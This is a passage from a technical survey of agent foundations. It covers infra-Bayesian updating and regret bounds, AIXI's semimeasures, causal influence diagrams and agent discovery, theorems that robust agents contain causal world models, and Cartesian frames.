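The best deterministic plan is therefore to announce "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent applies Bayes's rule to each environment. Announcing "heads" is now worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while announcing "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. A bonus of 0.01 for announcing "heads" at this point would make it deviate, although the plan was worth about twice as much as the deviation.

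The naive update fails because it discards the rewards from the tails branch. That branch contributed 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so REVERSE HEADS was the environment the agent needed to guard against. The infra-Bayesian update keeps these amounts. It replaces each distribution μ with an "affine measure", a pair (λμ, *b*) that gives a quantity *f* the value λ · E[*f*] + *b*, where E is the expected value under μ. After an observation, the update restricts each measure to the branch that occurred and adds the expected reward from the other branches to the offset *b*. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1.

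In the example, both environments have a scale of 1/2 after the coin lands heads, with offsets of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Rescaling changes both scales to 1 and the offsets to 0.5 and 0. Announcing "heads" is then worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0. Announcing "tails" is worth 0.5 and 1 in the same environments, so its worst case is 0.5 and the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, rescaling cancels the offset and the update reduces to Bayes's rule.

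The offset that makes this consistency possible depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in the branch that did not occur. Unlike a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent therefore can't update its beliefs without knowing its goals.

### Environments that respond to the agent's policy

The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. Diffractor and Vanessa represent such a predictor by a set of ordinary environments, one for each possible prediction. They also use what they call the "Nirvana trick", in which an environment gives the agent infinite reward if the agent's action ever contradicts the prediction built into that environment.

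Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a version of the problem in which the open box always holds $1 and the closed box holds either $10 or nothing. With a perfect predictor, the set contains two environments:

- In the first, the prediction is that the agent takes only the closed box. Taking one box gives 10, and taking both gives infinity.
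- In the second, the prediction is that the agent takes both boxes. Taking one box gives infinity, and taking both gives 1.

Taking one box yields 10 in the worst case and taking both yields 1, so the agent takes one box. The worst case is always an environment where the prediction is correct, because an incorrect prediction would give the agent infinite reward. The contents of the boxes are fixed within each environment, as causal decision theorists insist.

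Infinite rewards are awkward, and this form of the trick works only for deterministic policies. A later paper, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, uses losses instead of rewards, along with "semi-environments", whose probabilities may add up to less than one. Missing probability adds no loss, so it can serve as Nirvana. In AIXI, by contrast, missing probability adds no reward, so it is the worst outcome when rewards cannot be negative.

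An infra-Bayesian agent acts as an evidential agent would in Newcomb's problem, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. An evidential agent that has already seen tails refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update retains the value of the heads branch.

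According to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the theorem behind such results requires "pseudocausality". Roughly, the environment must not respond to what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero under its policy. A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates this condition. Omega fills the first box only if the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees the first box full, yet its policy for that case determines what it gets. If Omega sometimes fills the box at random, that case has positive probability and the condition holds.

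### Regret against an adversary

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how quickly an agent can learn which partial hypothesis is true. The agent acts for *T* rounds, and each hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to every action. In each round, an adversary who knows the whole history picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the agent's action. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of a benchmark, which is *T* times the best reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees. In the coin example, the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 400 if the agent can only bet on heads or tails.

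This benchmark is lower than the usual one for adversarial problems, the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy choose it because regret against the usual benchmark grows exponentially with episode length in some of these problems.

Their algorithm forecasts the outcome of every action in each round. It then randomizes over actions so as to limit its shortfall against any hypothesis that roughly fits the forecast. The size of the shortfall that it cannot avoid is the "decision-estimation coefficient", which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses with one distribution per action. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret is at most

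2*T* · dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ.

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient for hypotheses within a distance of about ε of the forecast, where ε = √(β/*T*) and β bounds the forecaster's total inaccuracy. The term α bounds the total amount by which the forecasts overestimate rewards, and δ is the probability that the forecaster's error bounds fail.

A problem counts as learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times *T*^*p* for some *p* < 1. It is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and both forecasting errors grow more slowly than *T*. It is not learnable if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The upper bound extends Foster and colleagues' theory, but the lower bound is weaker than theirs. For example, if dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is about *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound about *T*^(1/2).

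The forecaster is a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's forecasts deviate from it. The market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting. If there are finitely many outcomes and *N* hypotheses, then with probability 1 − δ the total inaccuracy is at most ln(2*N*/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, this is about 12, however long the agent runs. The bound resembles the Bayesian bound on prediction loss from the first section, but it needs only a true partial description.

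A forecast can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The bettors described so far have no reason to correct this forecast, because 0.9 satisfies the guarantee. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when forecast rewards are too high.

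They apply the theory to two problems. In the first, a generalization of linear bandits, the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average outcomes satisfy unknown linear constraints. In the second, the agent acts in repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions, and an adversary partly controls the transitions between states. In both, regret grows roughly as √*T*, so average regret falls by a factor of ten when there are a hundred times as many rounds. For the second problem, the best previous bound grew as *T*^(2/3).

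These bounds don't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. In this setting, the same guarantee holds in every round under the true hypothesis, whatever the agent did before. In the two-door example from the first section, an agent that chooses the wrong door never gets another chance. To fit that example into the framework, we would have to treat the agent's whole life as a single round, so it would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

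### What a computer can learn efficiently

Appel and Kosoy's bounds do not account for computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first polynomial-time learner for a class of these problems. In this class, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. The solutions to these equations must also cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle to its surface.

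The learner tracks a region of arm–outcome combinations that it considers possible. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the region count for less, and plays the arm with the best score. It keeps playing that arm until the average outcome is too far outside the region to be noise, then enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so there can be only about log *T* enlargements. If the penalty has weight λ, regret is at most about λ log *T* + *T*/λ, and λ = √*T* balances the two terms. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of *T*^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √*T* from their notes.

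Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, so their lower bound of √*T* also applies here, and the new bound is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. This relationship is an inclusion in the sense of the first section.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex, so the efficient learner does not cover arbitrary credal sets over even a few discrete outcomes. In most of the hard cases, the agent could not find the best arm efficiently even if it already knew the true hypothesis, so an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may be simpler than the world and still be hard to use.

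### Tests against Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In standard two-armed bandits, with a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. In Newcomb's problem, it chose the best policy for every level of predictor accuracy. With accuracy *a*, taking one box is worth 10*a* and taking both is worth 11 − 10*a*, so one box is better when *a* exceeds 0.55. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tested planning, not learning.

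Another test had two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

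Their most informative experiment involved a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, and the Bayesian agents had a prior. These are the results for Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward:

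| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. Pulling that arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better will avoid it once it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. The badly wrong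 prior put that chance at 1%, so a moderately cautious Bayesian agent would probably have avoided most of the damage too.

All of these problems have finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent's regret also grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments don't demonstrate the √*T* rates that Appel and Kosoy proved for their own algorithm.

### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

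The mostly safe worlds show that caution can have drawbacks. In principle, the rule could even give the agent no guidance. If the credal set includes a world in which a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case.

Infra-Bayesians reply that an agent can combine Knightian uncertainty with ordinary probabilities. If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 1%, it lowers the value of every policy in the same way, so the ranking of policies depends on the other 99%. This works, but somebody has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and the theory leaves that choice open.

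Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds support another reply. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose its class contains both "heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7" and "heads has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7". If both are true, the agent learns to get about 0.6 per round, not 0.4. But if its class contains only the first, the bounds don't require it to learn more. In the test with changing chances, the infra-Bayesian agent would have kept choosing the second arm even if the first had given more reward for a thousand rounds. This is sensible if the environment is adversarial, but it forgoes reward if the environment is indifferent to the agent.

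Another common complaint is that the mathematics is hard to learn. Diffractor and Vanessa warned that nobody could read their sequence in one sitting, and they now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which starts with credal sets and leaves the more general objects to its last part. The regret bounds need only credal sets, but readers who want the update rule or the results on Newcomb's problem still have to learn the more general objects.

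### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agents described so far are still dualistic, even though their hypotheses can be incomplete. In November 2021, Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, an attempt to remove the boundary between agent and world. AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's own percepts, so a hypothesis about physics also needs a "bridge rule" that specifies where in the physical world those percepts occur. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) is an interview about this problem and about naturalized induction, the question of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it.

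A physicalist hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own program. The agent chooses a policy by considering what the world would be like if its program output each one. A construction called the "bridge transform" determines which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts depend on that program's output. The agent's utility function depends on which programs run and what they output, so it doesn't need to refer specially to the agent's own percepts.

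The most contested part is the monotonicity principle, which allows only utility functions under which running an additional program never makes the world worse. If suffering consists of running certain programs, an agent that follows this principle cannot prefer a world without those programs, other things being equal. Most people have that preference, so the principle rules out many human values. In 2025, Marcus Ogren proposed a non-monotonic version of the framework.

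### AIXI's missing probability as ignorance

A proved result links the worst-case rule to AIXI. AIXI's beliefs are semimeasures, so some probability is usually missing. In the earlier example, the continuations 0 and 1 get 50% and 30%, which leaves 20% missing. The usual interpretation is that the sequence has a 20% chance of ending, which for an agent means death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers another interpretation, in which the 20% is ignorance about how the sequence continues. The semimeasure then represents the credal set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example, the probability of 0 lies between 50% and 70%.

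The Choquet integral computes expected values when probabilities don't add up to one. For a nonnegative quantity *f*, it is the area under the curve of the probability that *f* is at least *b*, plotted against *b*. For these semimeasures and any bounded *f*, it equals the lower expectation over the credal set. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it also equals AIXI's usual value function if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative values, and includes 0. Under these conditions, the worst way to continue a history is to receive 0 forever, which has the same value as dying.

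Their example of a "perilous" environment shows why the possible rewards must include 0. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^−*t*. An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 reaches its *t*-th reward with probability 2^−*t*, so its usual value is the sum of 2 · 4^−*t*, or 2/3. The usual value function therefore favours action 1, the safe action.

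But the only possible rewards here are 1 and 2, so the theorem doesn't apply. If we read the missing probability as ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. This adds another 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, for a total of 4/3. The value of the safe policy is still 1, so the ranking reverses. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would add nothing, and the value of always taking action 2 would stay at 2/3.

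The death and credal interpretations also differ when rewards can be negative. Under the death interpretation, an agent that dies keeps the total it has collected so far, whereas the worst continuation of its history would lower that total. More generally, a utility function defined on both histories that end and histories that don't fits the credal interpretation only if it gives each history that ends the same value as its worst possible continuation. The utility function of an agent that prefers death to some ways of living doesn't meet this condition.

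Within these limits, AIXI's value function is a special case of the worst-case rule. This result applies only to how the agent values policies, and it gives AIXI none of the infra-Bayesian regret bounds. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that a well-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might be a better response.

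## Causal influence diagrams: agents as systems that adapt to interventions

The frameworks so far start with an agent and describe how it should form beliefs and choose. Causal influence diagrams can also address the descriptive question from the first section: in a set of variables that affect one another, which are an agent's decisions, and what does that agent know about its world? The answers come from experiments that change how the world responds to a system's actions and record when the system's behaviour changes.

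### Causal graphs and d-separation

A Bayesian network consists of random variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a given value for every variable together is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

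The network is causal if each table describes a mechanism that we could change without altering the others. An intervention on a variable replaces its table, for example with a fixed value. Suppose there is a fire on 1% of days, and smoke on 90% of days with a fire and 2% of days without one. Seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire to about 31%. But if we make the smoke with a smoke machine (an example from Levine), the probability stays at 1%, because the intervention removes the arrow from fire to smoke.

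Judea Pearl's criterion of d-separation shows which variables must be independent, given the arrows alone. Take two variables, a set *Z* of variables whose values we know, and any path of arrows between the two, ignoring the arrows' directions. *Z* blocks the path at a middle variable *B* in either of two cases:

- The path runs through *B* (*A* → *B* → *C*) or out of it both ways (*A* ← *B* → *C*), and *B* is in *Z*.
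- Both arrows point into *B* (*A* → *B* ← *C*), and neither *B* nor anything downstream of it is in *Z*.

If *Z* blocks every path, the two variables are independent given *Z*. For example, the moves of two copies of a randomly chosen program are correlated, but knowing the program makes them independent. The reverse happens with two fair coins and a bell that rings when they match. The coins are independent until we hear whether the bell rings, and then either coin reveals the other. (Factored spaces generalize this criterion.)

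### Decisions and utilities

An influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal network. A decision node has no probability table until the agent's policy supplies one, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes. A utility node is a known function of its parents. Once we specify a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal network, and we can calculate the expected utility.

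*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

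### A test for agency

The diagram assumes we already know that the mouse is an agent and that it wants cheese. To let us find this out, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

A "mechanised" causal graph makes this precise by giving each variable a second node, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its parents. For the mouse, the mechanisms are its decision rule, the chance of slipping and the probable location of the cheese. The graph can have arrows between mechanisms. If we move the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will start to choose left, so the graph has an arrow from the cheese mechanism to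 the decision rule. It also has an arrow from the slipping mechanism to the decision rule, because with the cheese in its original place, the mouse would choose left if the ice usually sent it the wrong way.

A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. If we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse's response to the cheese mechanism passes the corresponding test, and disappears only if the mouse's choice stops having any effect. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels variables that respond in this way as decisions and the variables that prompt those responses as utilities.

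"Discovering Agents" proves that its algorithm recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism and that only decision rules adapt in this way. The theorem therefore shows how to locate optimizers, and what they optimize, in a system that contains them. It doesn't show that systems which adapt are optimizers.

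A thermostat is harder to classify than a rock. It turns on a heater when the room is cold. If we rewire it to a cooler, it will still switch on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

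The verdict depends on how much of the system's history we include, and Kenton and colleagues regard this dependence as an insight about where simple systems get their goals. It also depends on which variables we include. If we leave out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its utility. If a human and a robot share a single utility, which violates one of the assumptions, the algorithm merges them into one agent.

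### What an influence diagram leaves out

Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm that turns an influence diagram into a mechanised graph and prove that the two algorithms undo each other under stated conditions. This is a translation in the sense of the first section. It loses any mechanism that responds to another mechanism but is not an agent's decision rule, because an influence diagram cannot represent one.

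The loss can matter for safety. Researchers had proposed a content recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. The influence diagram supports the claim that it has no such incentive. But if the developers fitted the model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions, and therefore the policy the recommender learns. The recommender thus adapts to how its recommendations change people, and the mechanised graph shows this as a path of arrows that the influence diagram lacks.

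### Low regret requires a causal model

An agent that adapts well to many interventions must in some sense know how its world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim for an agent that makes a single decision. An experimenter applies local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as a constant or a flip from 0 to 1. The experimenter may also hide some of the agent's observations, or mix interventions by choosing between them at random with known probabilities. The agent learns which intervention or mixture is in force and responds with a policy. Its regret is how much lower the expected utility of this policy is than that of the best policy for the changed environment.

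The theorem's two main conditions are that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, and that no single choice is best in every environment. Under these conditions, for almost all influence diagrams, the policies of an agent whose regret never exceeds δ determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The errors in the model's probabilities are at most γ(δ), which is zero for δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With zero regret, the graph and all its probabilities are exact, but with positive regret the model may miss weak causal links.

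"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average, and so does not affect what the agent should do. Conversely, Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Richens and Everitt compare their result with the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that every good controller of a system contains a model of it. That theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and the function may be trivial. Their own conclusion is much stronger, but so is their premise, because the agent has to do well under every local intervention.

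### Reading the model from switching points

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent must choose treatment A or B for a patient whose type, 1 or 0, it cannot see. These are the probabilities of a cure:

| | Type 1 | Type 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Treatment B** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The experimenter sets the type to 1 with probability α and tells the agent α. Treatment A then cures with probability 0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.7α, and treatment B with probability 0.8 − 0.5α. The two probabilities are equal at α = 0.5, so an optimal agent chooses B below 0.5 and A above it.

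An observer who sees this switch but doesn't know the table learns only the ratio of A's advantage for type 1 to B's advantage for type 0. At the switching point, α times the first advantage equals (1 − α) times the second, so a switch at 0.5 means the two are equal. Both are 0.6 here, but the agent would also switch at 0.5 if both were 0.01.

To learn the actual numbers, the experimenter needs a comparison with a known value. Describe each patient by three facts: the type, whether A would cure the patient, and whether B would. The agent's choice changes none of these facts, as the theorem requires, and its utility is 1 if the chosen treatment works and 0 otherwise. Now the experimenter runs a second kind of test:

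- With probability *q*, the experimenter sets the type to 1 and makes B useless, but leaves the effect of A alone.
- Otherwise, the experimenter makes A useless and B certain to work.

The agent knows *q* but not which case it is in. A works with probability 0.9*q* and B with probability 1 − *q*, so the agent switches at *q* = 1/1.9, or about 0.526. The observer solves *xq* = 1 − *q* at that value of *q* for the unknown cure rate *x* and gets 0.9. In the same test with type 0, the agent switches at about 0.833, which gives a cure rate of 0.2. Since the two rates differ, the observer also learns that the type affects whether A works. Two similar tests give the rates for B.

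The experimenter can also find out how common each type is by leaving the type alone in the first case. If 30% of patients are of type 1, A works for 41% of patients overall and the agent switches at about 0.709. The experimenter calculates the 41% from this switching point, then combines it with the cure rates already found to get the 30%. The general proof works in the same order, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and moving back through their causes.

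An imperfect agent's switching points are less exact. If its regret can be as high as 0.02, it may choose either treatment whenever their success rates differ by 0.02 or less. In the test that gave an estimate of 0.9, it could switch anywhere between about 0.516 and 0.537, so the observer's estimate would lie between about 0.86 and 0.94. Richens and Everitt tried their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, and showed that it can recover the causal structure from an agent's choices alone.

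### Limits of the extracted model

These calculations require the observer to know the agent's utility function. Suppose the agent values a cure by A half as much as a cure by B, perhaps because A has side effects. It then switches where 0.45*q* = 1 − *q*, and an observer who assumes that all cures count equally will conclude that A cures 45% of type 1 patients. As Levine points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and model, so no method can recover both without further assumptions.

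The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, which is true of prediction and classification but not of most control problems. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also assumes that an observer knows the agent's policies exactly. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer needs when each one shows only a single action, drawn at random from the policy.

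The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent stores the model. An agent that looked up the right choice for every intervention in a huge table would satisfy it as well as one that reasons about causes. If the agent instead retrains after each intervention, the theorem shows only that the training data, taken together, determine the causal model. The agent need not have known the model beforehand, much as the thermostat's ability to adapt lay with its designers. The recovered model is also expressed in the experimenter's variables, which may differ from the agent's own, a problem addressed by work on natural latents.

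### Agents with multi-step goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the environment. Here the experimenter varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. The environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is either a chain of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between several such chains. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

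The method again relies on a switching point. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3, and we want to learn this number from the agent. We give it this goal: either raise your left hand and then press the button 100 times with the lamp lighting at most *k* times, or raise your right hand and then press it 100 times with the lamp lighting more than *k* times. The agent cannot influence how often the lamp lights in 100 presses, so it should raise the hand that goes with the likelier result. An optimal agent raises its right hand for *k* up to 29 and its left hand from 30 on, and switching at 30 out of 100 presses gives an estimate of 0.3.

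For a transition with true probability *P*, the error of such an estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of chained sub-goals. The lamp goal has 201 sub-goals, one for the first move and two for each press (one for reaching the button and one for the result). The bound is about 0.05 for an optimal agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent is about 0.003, three times the probability, so an agent can do well without knowing much about rare events.

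Richens, Abel and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that are competent only at goals for the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. In their experiments with agents that had learned to achieve deeper goals, the average error fell roughly as 1/√*n*. They recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

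*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the environment's state. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. The lamp example shows why a limit like this is needed. An agent that flips a coin to decide which hand to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its behaviour reveals nothing about the lamp. The paper also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough, with an error of order (log *n*)/*n*.

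### Why the theorems do not cover AIXI or embedded agents

AIXI meets few of these conditions. Its environments can depend on the whole history, have infinitely many states and contain traps, such as the two doors with no way back. Richens, Abel and colleagues require that the agent can always return. AIXI also has a single reward signal instead of a list of goals, though we could represent several goals with an environment that first displays a goal and then rewards the agent for achieving it.

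The requirement of low regret is harder to meet. AIXI with a dogmatic prior may follow a bad policy forever, so its regret has no useful bound. AIXI has a world-model by definition, but without the regret condition the theorems cannot establish that the model is accurate. The same AIXI would also fail Kenton and colleagues' test. If its prior makes it do nothing, it will never discover that we have changed the consequences of its other actions, so it will not adapt.

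Infra-Bayesian agents fail the regret condition for a different reason. Their regret bounds compare them with what a true partial hypothesis guarantees, whereas these theorems compare the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. In the earlier test with two arms whose chances could change, the infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, so we can infer almost nothing about the actual chances from its behaviour.

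Interventions are a problem for an embedded agent because the experimenter must be able to change any variable that influences the utility while leaving the agent intact. If the agent's own hardware is one of these variables, some interventions will damage or replace the agent. An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, and may have no room for a causal model of everything that matters to it. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that cannot contain this model cannot have low regret under every intervention. They expect that agents robust to fewer interventions still reveal part of the model, but have not proved how much.

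### Decision theories as operations on a graph

Copies and predictors create another difficulty, because changing an agent's decision rule also changes what they do. Mechanised graphs can represent this with arrows between mechanisms, and MacDermott and co-authors used them in 2023 to characterize different decision theories. The Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program shows how this can work. The graph has an arrow from the shared program to each player's move, and arrows from both moves to the utility. There are three ways to evaluate cooperation:

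- Condition on the agent's own move. The move is then evidence about the program and so about the other move. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends cooperation.
- Intervene on the agent's own move. This removes the arrow from the program to that move, so the other move stays as likely as before. This is causal decision theory, which recommends defection.
- Intervene on the program. Both moves change together, so cooperation is again better. This corresponds roughly to functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of a decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

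The first and third methods disagree when the correlation has another source. Suppose a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to fall ill, while the gum is harmless. Conditioning on chewing raises the probability of illness, but changing the rule a person uses to decide whether to chew does not change the gene. Evidential reasoning may therefore count against chewing gum, whereas both kinds of intervention show no harm in it.

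The same distinction explains a difference between AIXI and joint AIXI. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a mixture over possible systems, updated by Bayes's rule except that the agent's past actions are treated as interventions. An intervention removes the arrow from the unknown system to the action, so the action leaves the mixture's weights unchanged and only percepts count as evidence. Ordinary AIXI updates its weights this way, while joint AIXI's own actions also shift the weights of its hypotheses.

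Expressing decision theories as operations on one graph translates their rules for evaluating acts, but someone must still construct the graph and decide whether two programs share a mechanism. This is easy for exact copies but harder for two FairBots with different code, each of which acts on what it can prove about the other. Mechanised graphs allow loops, so we could draw arrows both ways between the FairBots' mechanisms, but both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would be solutions. The arrows alone don't determine which one occurs, so we need a further argument, such as Löb's theorem, to show that the FairBots cooperate.

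## Cartesian frames and factored spaces: different ways to divide up the world

The causal methods of the previous section start from a list of variables, and their results depend on that list. If the list omits the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm identifies a position as the mouse's goal. Scott Garrabrant, who also led the work on logical induction, developed two frameworks that assume less. Cartesian frames, from 2020, treat the line between agent and environment as one of many possible divisions of the same world. Factored spaces, which he introduced in 2021 as "finite factored sets", do the same for the list of variables and derive an order of time from the result. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticizes traditional models for taking agent and environment as basic and for allowing only one way to divide the world into variables.

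### What an agent can ensure, control and observe

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set *W* of possible worlds as a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world *a* · *e* for every *a* in *A* and *e* in *E*. We can write a frame as a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

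Suppose Ann and Ben each vote for pizza or home cooking. If their votes match, they eat what they voted for, and otherwise they eat leftovers. This is the frame with Ann as the agent:

| | Ben votes for pizza | Ben votes for home cooking |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann votes for pizza** | pizza | leftovers |
| **Ann votes for home cooking** | leftovers | home cooking |

The same evening has other frames. If Ben is the agent, his votes become the rows. If the couple is the agent, there are four rows, one for each pair of votes, and a single column, because the two votes together determine the outcome.

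An agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the set if it can do both. The couple can ensure pizza, but Ann can't, because both of her rows contain leftovers. She can prevent pizza by voting for home cooking, and home cooking by voting for pizza. But she can't both ensure and prevent the same set of worlds, so she doesn't control any set.

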